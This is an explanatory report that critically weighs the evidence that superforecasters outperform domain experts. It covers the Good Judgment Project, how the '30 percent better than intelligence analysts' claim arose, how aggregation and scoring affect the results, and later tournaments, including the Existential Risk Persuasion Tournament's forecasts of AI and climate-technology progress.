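# Critiques of the evidence that superforecasters outperform domain experts

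## What is claimed about superforecasters, and what did the 2022 review conclude?

A superforecaster is someone who finished in the top 2 percent of forecasters in a year of the Good Judgment Project, or who later received the title from the company Good Judgment. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and estimated probabilities for the same questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The Good Judgment Project won. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of it, sells superforecasters' forecasts.

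Superforecasters are generalists, famous largely because they are said to predict better than domain experts, meaning people with professional or academic knowledge of the subject. The strongest version of the claim is that they beat intelligence analysts who can read classified reports. This account combines several claims, and the evidence for some is far better than for others.

### Picking the top 2 percent

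*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how superforecasters were selected. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers who had at least a bachelor's degree and were willing to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers randomly assigned them to twelve conditions, which differed in the training people received and in whether they worked alone, alone but with access to other people's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market, where participants trade contracts on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. At the end of the year, the researchers put the five best performers from each condition, sixty people in all, into five elite teams of twelve. They made a new selection each year.

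Sixty out of 2,246 is closer to 3 percent than to 2, and taking the top five from each condition doesn't necessarily select the sixty best scores overall. Both points are minor, but they are a reminder that the researchers chose the cutoff.

They scored everyone with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The project's own papers add the matching square for the "no" side of the question, which doubles every score, to 0.02 or 1.62 in this example. The doubling cancels out when one group's score is divided by another's.

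The percentages in popular accounts come from such ratios. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) worked out from the project's published tables that "X percent better" means a Brier score X percent lower. This difference is smaller than it sounds. A forecaster who always says 80 percent, and is right 80 percent of the time, averages 0.16. One who always says 87 percent, and is right 87 percent of the time, averages about 0.113, which is roughly 30 percent better but reflects only seven more correct calls in every hundred.

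### Luck, skill and effort

In the second year, the superforecasters outscored every other group by a wide margin, and the researchers found no sign that the group as a whole had slid back toward the average. Such a slide would be expected if they had come top by luck, as someone could in any contest with two thousand entrants. Some experts predicted it when the project informally asked them what would happen to its elite teams, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*.

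According to Kokotajlo, about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than chance would produce, and the rest dropped out. The group may have held steady partly because the sixty now worked with one another and had a flattering title. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), the project's researchers call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". How large each part is remains unclear, and Tetlock and colleagues listed how well these people would have done without the label as one of their open questions.

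David Manheim, an early superforecaster, doubted that the label adds much. Answering the question *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* (2020), Manheim agreed that the same people did better year after year but saw no natural cutoff at the top 2 percent. Manheim attributed much of the gap to effort, since the best forecasters followed the news and kept revising their forecasts, while people who had lost interest let theirs go out of date.

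The project's data support the claim about effort. In the second year, superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But Mellers and colleagues also found that superforecasters were ahead in a question's first week, when few forecasts can have become outdated. They averaged 0.25 on the project's doubled scale, against 0.38 to 0.40 for ordinary teams, so frequent updating can't fully explain their advantage. Some people do forecast unusually well, but the experiment compared volunteers only with other volunteers, so it doesn't show whether they forecast better than experts.

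### The 2022 review

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The review first separates three claims, which are that forecasters might beat the general public, simple statistical models, or experts. The claim about experts has three versions. Forecasters might beat experts who hold classified information, the plain average of many forecasts might beat experts, or a forecast aggregated by a more sophisticated method might. The project's best method, for instance, gave more weight to some forecasters and less to older forecasts, then extremized the result, pushing it closer to 0 or 1 because a plain average tends to be too cautious.

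The reviewers reported spending only 2.1 person-weeks on the review. They started from a supplied list of studies and authors, followed references from those, and searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "superforecasters" and "wisdom of crowds". They also searched for studies funded by the IARPA program behind the tournament, but found none. They looked at things people commonly bet on, including sports, elections and the Oscars, and used a database of niche prediction markets to find one on Hollywood films and another on the US Supreme Court. They stated how confident they were in their conclusions, though not in every case.

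| Claim | Conclusion in the review | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters beat the public | True | 99% |
| Forecasters beat simple models | True | 95% |
| Forecasters beat experts with classified information | Not established. The project's best aggregation method beat the analysts' prediction market, partly through better aggregation; the forecasters' own market did about as well as the analysts' | 85% |
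| Averaged forecasters beat experts | No. In the same study the plain average did notably worse than the analysts | None given |
| Aggregated forecasters beat experts | One unpublished study pitted crowd against crowd, and forecasters led by about 3% | None given |
| The bar for becoming a top forecaster may be low | Expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly were enough to match the best | 33% |
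| Expertise may pay more in complex fields such as machine learning | It might be better to recruit able practitioners who are keen on forecasting | 40% |

The 2022 review calls the 99 percent claim almost trivial, since people who enter forecasting tournaments follow the news more closely than most and care more about getting things right. Superforecasting became famous for the claim about experts, but the review's main finding there was that few studies had compared the two groups, and that their quality left "much to be desired". In some studies the experts had aims other than accuracy, and in others there were too few experts to make a good combined forecast. The study that the review rated best, on disease forecasting, found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

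The last two rows of the table are easy to misquote, because confidences of 33 and 40 percent mean that the reviewers thought the statements more likely wrong than right, or at least weren't prepared to bet on them at even odds. They took the machine learning guess seriously because anyone predicting which abilities will emerge in larger models has to understand the models first, and because researchers in the field might be more open to forecasting if their own colleagues were doing it. These are arguments about what ought to be true, and no study in the review tested them.

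### A correction, and who was arguing

The review originally said that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community in a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, the usual source for the "30 percent better" figure. A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the winning forecasts came from a pool of thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the wording, citing a 2017 paper in which the Good Judgment Project's own leaders had described the result the same way. Within two days, Leech and Yagudin changed "superforecasters" to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method", and a representative of Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

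Oliver took the correction as good news for forecasters, since even a mostly ordinary crowd had beaten the analysts. That is a fair reading of the score, but a result from such a crowd doesn't directly test the famous claim that superforecasters outperform analysts. Yagudin added a note that the authors knew of no research making that comparison. In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two officers of Good Judgment, admit to "imprecise language" on Good Judgment's website and say that the company has no directly comparable data.

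Few people in this argument were disinterested. Yagudin is a competitive forecaster who co-leads the forecasting group Samotsvety, and the review mentions a tournament in which Yagudin's team had a relative Brier score four times better than that of the designated "top forecaster" team. A forecaster has some reason to want forecasting to look good, and perhaps to want a rival's brand to look less special. On the other side, Warren Hatch commented on behalf of Good Judgment, which sells the product under discussion. Oliver, the most persistent critic, stated no affiliation in the comments.

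Hatch objected that most of the research in the review does not include superforecasters, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about them. The objection is sound, but it weakens Good Judgment's case as much as the reviewers', because existing comparisons with experts that mostly leave out superforecasters can't show that superforecasters win, either. Hatch added that the company would rather combine superforecasters with experts than compare them. That may well be the best way to get a good forecast, but a buyer can't tell from a combined forecast which group is responsible for its accuracy.

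### Why Tetlock's 2005 book does not settle it

Many people would say that Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) had already answered the question. It reported on about 29,000 predictions gathered from 284 experts over nearly two decades, and is best remembered for the claim that the experts did little better than chance and no better than "dilettantes".

The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years in their field. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that for each question they rated how likely each of three outcomes was, for example whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain. They barely beat a "chimp" that gave every outcome an equal chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. They were no more accurate inside their own specialty than outside it.

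The dilettantes in Tetlock's book were also experts. Leech went back to the book a month after the review came out and found that the main experiment compared people with PhDs working in their own area with people with PhDs working outside it. Tetlock does not define "dilettante" until the last appendix, and Leech admitted to having misremembered the result as a win for generalists. The closest group to ordinary members of the public was a set of Berkeley undergraduates, and the experts beat them easily. The book therefore suggests that deep knowledge of a particular country or topic adds little to a general training in politics or economics, but it contains no evidence about talented amateurs, because nobody had identified any when Tetlock collected the data. For that reason, Yagudin thought its evidence was a poor fit for the review's question. The review covers the book in an appendix.

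The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock promised them anonymity to secure their cooperation, there were no public winners or losers, and Tetlock and colleagues later acknowledged that the study "was not designed to incentivize optimal performance". The experts' scores would be a poor comparison for those of volunteers who made nearly eight forecasts per question and could see a leaderboard.

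The economist Bryan Caplan raised another objection in *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), soon after the book appeared. He noticed that the study avoided bothering the experts with "dumb" questions. That rule excludes questions on which a field has reached a solid consensus, and the experts would presumably have done well on those. Caplan accepted that the experts were still overconfident on contested questions. But his objection does weaken the broader inference that expertise is worth little for prediction.

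### The 2023 restatement

A year after the review, Leech and Yagudin wrote up their view for a policy audience in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). Its tone is friendlier to forecasters than the review's, but they still report that their confidence in the forecasters' advantage "took a hit". They tentatively conclude that in fields such as politics, top forecasters have a small average advantage over both experts and prediction markets, and that combining sources probably works best.

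At one point they go further and suspect an advantage of "10% or more" for the best forecasters over experts with no training in probabilities. The closest comparisons they cite don't fully support that figure. One is a 10 percent lead over intelligence analysts that was not statistically significant. The other is the 3 percent lead in disease forecasting, which they think may understate the gap because the experts in that study had volunteered to forecast. The "10% or more" figure is best read as an informed hunch. The article opens by citing the 2005 result about "dilettantes" as a case of nonexperts keeping up with experts, a misreading that Leech had corrected the previous spring.

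Leech and Yagudin's article contains a better argument for consulting forecasters, one that doesn't require them to be more accurate than the best experts. A forecaster's track record is public and easy to check, but a policymaker looking for a good expert has mostly publications and job titles to go on. So the practical choice may be between the best forecaster and an average expert. Leech and Yagudin write in a footnote that there is not enough data to tell how the best forecasters would compare with the best experts.

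## Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

The 30 percent figure comes from David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Ignatius argued that the National Security Agency was collecting far more than it had the judgment to use. He wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst with access to intercepted communications, and took this as evidence that secret data don't guarantee good predictions. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. He didn't report the number of questions, the scoring rule or the method of combining forecasts.

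### How the figure spread

In *Judging political judgment*, the project's leaders, Tetlock and Mellers (2014), called the result "a notable upset" and referred readers to Ignatius's column for it. Much of the information about the analysts' side was classified, which may explain why they cited a journalist on their own project. Christian Ruhl, who commented on Leech and Yagudin's review, says Ignatius got the result from a leak. Tetlock and Mellers worded their claim carefully, crediting the tournament's "best practices" and mentioning neither superforecasters nor a percentage.

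Kokotajlo quotes an insider's account that the project as a whole beat the analysts' prediction market by "25 or 30 percent". According to the same account, the superforecasters beat the project's own market by about that margin. People could easily have merged these two results. By 2017 the project's leaders were writing that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30 percent. The claim also appears in *The Superforecasters*, a profile of Mellers in the magazine Luckbox, and Good Judgment had a web page on superforecasters and the analysts' market. The company has since corrected its wording. But *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), which Mellers and Tetlock co-wrote, still cites the usual study as showing that elite forecasters beat analysts who had classified information.

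Ignatius can't have gotten the number from that study. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, the two Good Judgment officers, fewer than 20 percent of its questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest that he may have seen results from the tournament's second year, but they say they don't know. If so, the original 30 percent came from an unpublished comparison, and the study supported it only later.

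### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

Seth Goldstein managed the tournament for IARPA. In an unpublished 2015 paper, he and three colleagues compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), a market on a classified network that only US intelligence personnel could use. The market opened in 2010, and participants traded with points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before funding ran out in 2020.

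The comparison covered 139 questions that ran on both platforms between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the tournament's third year. The ICPM had a Brier score of about 0.23. The project's most accurate method, All Surveys Logit, scored about 0.15, which is 34.7 percent lower. This method took recent forecasts from selected participants in the project's prediction polls, where people state probabilities directly. It gave more weight to participants with better records, more expertise and stronger psychometric profiles, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1.

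In the same study, the project's own prediction market beat the ICPM by 10 percent, which is the statistically insignificant lead that Leech and Yagudin cite in IFP's article. Their review also noted that the plain average of the project's forecasts did worse than the ICPM. So the volunteers lost to the analysts, roughly tied with them, or beat them by a third, depending on how their forecasts are combined.

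The project's data make the 10 percent figure believable. In the third year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to two markets that differed only in design. In the first, traders dealt with an automated market maker that always quoted a price, as on the ICPM. In the second, they had to find someone to take the opposite side of a trade. Atanasov and colleagues report scores of 0.211 for the first market and 0.245 for the second over 147 questions, a slightly different set from Goldstein's. The first score is about 8 percent better than the ICPM's 0.23, and the second is about 7 percent worse. Changing the market's design therefore made more difference than replacing intelligence analysts with volunteers.

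Neither of Goldstein's comparisons isolates superforecasters. All 126 superforecasters forecast in polls that year, not in the project's market, so the 10 percent result compares ordinary volunteers with analysts. Yagudin argued that All Surveys Logit would perform at superforecaster level, even though it included other forecasters, because it weighted people by past performance. That is plausible, but no one has reported how much of the total weight superforecasters received.

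### What aggregation can do alone

Suppose every forecaster in a group gives an event a 70 percent chance. If each has seen a different part of the evidence, 70 percent is too low, because the group as a whole has more evidence than any one member. One correction is to square the odds, which raises them from 2.33 to 1 (70 percent) to 5.44 to 1 (84.5 percent).

If the true chance is 0.845, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected squared error of 0.845 × 0.30² + 0.155 × 0.70² = 0.152. A forecast of 0.845 lowers that to 0.131, an improvement of about 14 percent with the same people and the same information. But if the forecasters all read the same newspapers and 70 percent was right to begin with, extremizing raises the expected error from 0.210 to 0.231. The project used past results to decide how much to extremize. By the fourth year it was raising the odds to the power 1.5 for ordinary teams and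 1.32 for superforecasters, which is milder than squaring them.

The fourth-year results also show what these adjustments achieved, because the project then had ordinary forecasters and superforecasters in both markets and polls. The scores below, from Atanasov and colleagues, cover 136 questions and use the project's doubled scale, as Goldstein's appear to.

| Fourth-year group | Market price | Poll, plain average | Poll, full algorithm |
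|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

The full algorithm, with its weights, preference for recent forecasts and extremizing, improved the ordinary polls by 11 percent and the superforecasters' polls by 6 percent. Extremizing alone, applied to prices in the superforecasters' market with the 1.32 exponent, improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, about 7 percent, without any change in the traders' forecasts.

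In Goldstein's headline comparison, only one side had these advantages. The ICPM's forecast was its market price, in which an analyst's influence depended on how much they staked, and nobody extremized it. Leech and Yagudin's review suggests that a good aggregation method would have improved the analysts' forecasts too. Yagudin thought the improvement might be dramatic, since the two markets had scored so similarly, but no one has published a test of this.

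The later data suggest that the format explains less of the gap than the review implied. With an automated market maker, the project's fourth-year markets trailed its fully aggregated polls by 6 percent among ordinary forecasters and 10 percent among superforecasters, and the overall difference was not significant. The format may have hurt the ICPM's accuracy more, because only people with clearances can trade on a classified market, and there may be few of them on any one question. Even so, a 10 percent edge between the markets and another 10 percent for the polls would combine to 19 percent, well short of 34.7 percent.

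The superforecasters included in All Surveys Logit may explain some of the rest of the gap. In the third year, the method's score was about 29 percent better than that of the project's better market. A year later, the superforecasters' polls beat the ordinary market by 27 percent. The questions were different, so the similar margins don't prove anything, but they fit Yagudin's guess that the algorithm performed about as well as superforecasters. Weighting people by their record is a way of finding the skilled ones, so not everything the algorithm added was a statistical trick. But the comparison was unfair because nobody looked for the skilled analysts in the same way.

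### Picking the winner, and scoring by the day

Goldstein and colleagues chose All Surveys Logit after seeing that it performed best of about twenty methods. Choosing a method this way tends to overstate how well it would do next time. They replied that several other project methods came within 2 percent of it, so the choice can't have added much. But if those methods used similar weights and extremizing, the reply doesn't address the unequal aggregation.

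The scoring rule is a subtler problem. Goldstein's scores average the Brier score over every day a question was open, then across questions. Many tournament questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and closed early if it did. Suppose a question can stay open for up to two days, with a 20 percent chance of the event on each day. On the first morning, the true chance that it will happen is 36 percent. If it happens that day, the first forecast makes up the entire score for the question. If it doesn't, the first forecast counts for only half. Early "yes" outcomes therefore get extra weight, and a forecaster who wants the best expected score should say about 47 percent on the first morning instead of 36.

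The project scored its poll participants by this daily average, so they had a reason to inflate. Traders on the ICPM and on the project's market earned points by trading and had no such reason. According to the review, the flaw could have favored the polls in the comparison, although nobody has estimated by how much. It should not have affected the comparison between the two markets.

Goldstein and colleagues suggested further explanations for the gap. The project paid its volunteers, though not much. In the third year, it gave a $250 gift certificate to anyone who made at least 25 forecasts. Analysts may also have a "secrecy heuristic", a tendency to trust information more because it is secret. If that explains the gap, access to classified information would have made the analysts' forecasts worse, which is close to Ignatius's point. The study can't separate this effect from the other possible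 causes.

### Good Judgment's indirect comparison

Without a direct comparison, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler rely on the project's fourth year, when it gave superforecasters a market of their own. The project's chief data scientist compared that market with All Surveys Logit on the same questions and found no statistically significant difference. All Surveys Logit had beaten the ICPM, the analysts' market, by 34.7 percent the year before. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler therefore regard this indirect comparison as the closest anyone can come to comparing the two markets.

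The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equal accuracy, because 136 questions aren't enough to detect a modest gap. Superforecasters' polls beat their market by 10 percent in the same year, which wasn't significant either, so the tie with All Surveys Logit could hide a difference of that size. The same caution applies to skeptics who treat the project market's 10 percent lead over the ICPM as zero.

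A better version of Good Judgment's argument uses only markets, which avoids the unequal aggregation. In the third year, ordinary volunteers in a market scored about 10 percent lower than the ICPM. In the fourth, superforecasters in a market scored 20 percent lower than ordinary volunteers. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, a 28 percent lead for superforecasters over the ICPM. If the 10 percent was only noise, the lead is 20 percent. So the popular figure of 30 percent may not be far off as an estimate of how much better superforecasters would have done than the ICPM.

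The estimate still combines data from two years with different questions, and it assumes that the ICPM would have stayed at the level of ordinary volunteers. The project also did not assign superforecasters to their market at random. Of the 122 traders, 82 came straight from the project's ordinary markets, while most of the established superforecasters chose the polls.

More importantly, the argument compares the top 2 percent of one group with all participants in the other. The top 2 percent of the ICPM's 4,300 participants would be 86 people. If IARPA had given them their own market, they would probably have beaten the full ICPM too, perhaps by a similar margin. The indirect comparison supports the view that people with excellent records forecast better than an unselected crowd of analysts. But it can't show that generalists with excellent records beat analysts with excellent records, which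 one would need to know before concluding that classified access and expertise don't help.

### Does the ICPM stand for expert analysis?

Beating the ICPM counts as beating experts only if its prices reflected expert opinion, which Ruhl doubts. Intelligence analysts specialize, but the tournament's questions ranged widely, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the ruble. Participants chose their own questions, and some may have stuck to what they knew, while others treated the market as a game or a break from work. There are no public data on which was more common. The agencies also did not rely on the market for their official judgments. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it.

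Those reports are a better example of what expert analysts produce. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared them with the market in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the consensus of specialists from several agencies, and posted them as questions on the ICPM. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts, less expert than the reports' writers, read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's forecasts missed the outcome by 0.302 and the reports' implied forecasts by 0.416.

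Taken at face value, this helps the forecasters' case considerably. If the ICPM beats the best written analysis, and the project beats the ICPM, then the project beats the experts by an even wider margin. Stastny and Lehner also addressed the objection that the market had newer information. The ICPM's lead was smallest on the questions they had posted longest after publication, and it remained when the readers took current events into account. But the readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

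Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is…*, went back to the data and found something the original paper had left out. Before opening each report, the readers had also given their own forecasts. Mandel calculated Brier scores for all of these, on the ordinary scale, where answering 50 percent to everything earns 0.25:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
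| ICPM | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, analysts working alone were as accurate as the market. Afterward they scored 20 percent better than the market, although that lead could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The forecasts they attributed to the reports were no better than saying 50 percent every time. Mandel suspected that these estimates reflected the analysts more than the reports. Analysts' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the ones they attributed to the reports, and those who forecast well themselves also attributed accurate forecasts to the reports.

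Stastny and Lehner replied that some correlation is inevitable, because both sets of numbers are forecasts of the same events. A reader's own forecasts correlated at 0.43 with that reader's interpretations of the reports, but they also correlated at 0.26 on average with other readers' interpretations. From the difference, they estimated that readers' bias accounted for roughly 12 percent of the variance. They added that vague reports have no true implied probability, so the fair way to test them is by how readers understand them.

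The reply is convincing on bias. It also makes the finding about communication, since a report can contain excellent analysis without making the odds clear to its readers. And it doesn't explain why lone analysts did as well as a market with several hundred regular participants. That result comes from only five readers and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it is, though, the ICPM was a weak benchmark, and analysts with the reports in front of them might have beaten it by as wide a margin as a good crowd of volunteers.

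Evidence from Canada weakly suggests the same thing. Tetlock and Mellers noted that the project's best teams had Brier scores similar to those of Canadian intelligence analysts whom Mandel and a colleague had studied. They warned against reading much into the similarity because the Canadian questions may have been easier. That warning also applies to comparisons that favor superforecasters. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the ICPM and to analysts working in their usual way, individually or in small teams. The ICPM lost its funding the following year.

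## What happens when forecasters and domain experts answer the same questions?

In a fair test, both groups would answer the same questions, on a subject the experts work on. The groups would be about the same size, the researchers would combine each group's forecasts in the same way, and everyone would have the same chances to update. The comparison with the analysts' classified market used the same questions, but the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways, and the analysts may not have been experts on the subjects of the questions.

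Group size matters because averaging cancels individual errors. Suppose the forecasts in a large group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average forecast of n randomly chosen members then has an expected squared error 0.2²/n higher than that of the whole group's average. The excess is 0.008 with five people and 0.0004 with a hundred. If the whole group would score 0.16, five people would score about 5 percent worse than a hundred equally skilled people, which is a larger gap than some of the leads people argue about.

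The forecasters also have to be superforecasters if the result is to bear on the famous claim. In most of these studies they weren't.

### Disease outbreaks

The disease-forecasting study that Leech and Yagudin rated best in their review was a tournament that ran from January 2019 to March 2020. Its 61 questions covered 19 diseases, and 562 volunteers answered at least one. One type of question asked how many US states would report high levels of flu-like illness. The organizers recruited mainly through public-health newsletters and networks, so 69 percent of participants had a professional background in health. They also invited people with good records on Hypermind, a commercial prediction market. The 132 who joined were proven forecasters but not superforecasters.

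Seven of the final top ten had a health background and five were vetted Hypermind forecasters, which means that two people were both. One of those two won. The published totals allow a rough breakdown:

| Background | Participants | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional and vetted forecaster | 11 | 2 |
| Vetted forecaster only | 121 | 3 |
| Health professional only | about 377 | 5 |
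| Neither | about 53 | 0 |

People with both forecasting skill and health expertise did best relative to their numbers, and vetted forecasters did somewhat better than health professionals. But ten people are too few to prove much. Participants also gained points for every day they beat the median forecast, so the leaderboard partly rewarded persistence.

The unpublished extension of this study compared crowds instead of individuals. The forecasters' crowd led the health professionals' by about 3 percent, and people skilled in both again did best. This is one of the fairer comparisons because the questions were in the experts' field and everyone used the same platform. Its main flaw is that participants could see an average of recent forecasts on a question after making their own first forecast. Each group could therefore use the other's forecasts, which would shrink any real gap.

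Aggregating forecasts affected accuracy far more than the forecasters' backgrounds did. The median participant scored 0.465 (lower is better), no better than assigning every possible answer an equal probability. The plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and the full algorithm scored 0.245, better than any individual.

### COVID-19

The pandemic led to quicker and rougher comparisons. In March 2020, a group of US epidemiologists predicted on average that the country would have about 20,000 cases by a date later that month, but the count reached 122,653. The miss became a popular example of expert failure, but nobody had asked the same question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, so there was no generalist forecast to compare with the experts' prediction. Some readers also suspected that the news site FiveThirtyEight had printed the wrong date next to the experts' forecasts,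 although one of its journalists said the chart was right.

Surveys of epidemiologists later began to include Metaculus forecasts. In the first direct comparison, the experts did modestly better, but Metaculus overtook them as more outcomes came in. Early write-ups of the exercise therefore support the opposite conclusion from later ones.

One defense of the epidemiologists, which can't be the whole explanation, is that they model a disease under given policies and don't specialize in guessing what governments will do. By late April or May 2020, users of Metaculus and of Good Judgment Open, the company's public site, were generally also ahead on forecasts for the following week. A new policy could hardly affect the count that soon, because infected people take days to develop symptoms and days more to get a test result. But the websites' users could revise their forecasts continually, whereas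 the epidemiologists filled in a survey, and anyone could join either site, so these results don't show how superforecasters would have done.

Nikos Bosse and colleagues ran a more controlled exercise in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2021, collecting weekly forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths from self-described experts and non-experts. The self-described experts were better calibrated on cases, meaning that their stated uncertainty matched the outcomes better, but not on deaths.

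### Predicting experiments

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics, students and online workers to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives, a subject close to the academics' own work. The academics beat the non-experts as a group, but non-experts selected for their earlier accuracy beat the academics.

This is good evidence that a short track record can identify people worth listening to. As a test of generalists against experts, it has the same problem as Good Judgment's indirect comparison with the intelligence analysts, because it compares the best of one group with all of the other. The selected non-experts also weren't superforecasters as this report uses the term.

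### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) comes closest to a fair test, and it used real superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the rest as mostly people who studied the risks in question at universities, research labs or think tanks. According to the same paper, participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy.

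The two groups were similar in size, answered the same questions and had the same opportunities to revise their forecasts. Discussion in mixed groups could have made the comparison less clear, as the visible average did in the disease tournament. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI.

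By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The organizers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and found "overall performance parity". According to their summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain had nearly identical scores. Even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. A gap of that size separates someone in the middle of the field from someone at about the 57th percentile. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap ten times as large.

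Tetlock is a co-author of the tournament's main paper, so hostility toward superforecasters is unlikely to explain the result. But the result is based on 38 questions, many of them about the same few subjects, such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. If one surprise in a field decides several questions at once, the number of independent tests is well below 38. A modest advantage for either group could have gone unnoticed.

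Superforecasters' supporters could also object that the format kept superforecasters from using one of their strengths. In the Good Judgment Project they revised their forecasts constantly, but XPT participants submitted their last ones in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then waited up to three years for the outcomes. The restriction was fair in that it applied to both groups, but it meant the tournament measured how well people forecast far ahead, not how well they follow the news. The objection is only partly convincing, since the project's superforecasters were already ahead in a question's first week.

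Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple algorithms that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Experts had lost to similar rules in Tetlock's 2005 book, but this time superforecasters lost too. That is hard to reconcile with Leech and Yagudin's review, which gives 95 percent confidence that forecasters beat simple models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such rules are hard to beat on these questions but can fail badly when a trend breaks.

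Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. For someone commissioning a forecast, asking several people seems to matter much more than choosing between forecasters and domain experts.

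### AI and climate technology

Superforecasters and domain experts tied overall, but the results varied by field. AI progressed faster than either group expected, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
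|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities give average Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The experts' score is 29 percent lower, close to the widely cited margin in favor of superforecasters. Answering 50 percent to every question would have produced a far better score than either group's.

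Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view, but that assumes the outcomes were independent, and all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence.

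Experts' forecasts about climate technology were further off than superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

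In all six cases, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. Change came quickly in AI and slowly in climate technology, so this tendency made the experts look better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology. This could happen even if both groups were equally knowledgeable. People tend to enter a field because they think it will matter, and then they hear about its promising prototypes. Superforecasters developed their skills on questions where expecting no change was usually a good starting point.

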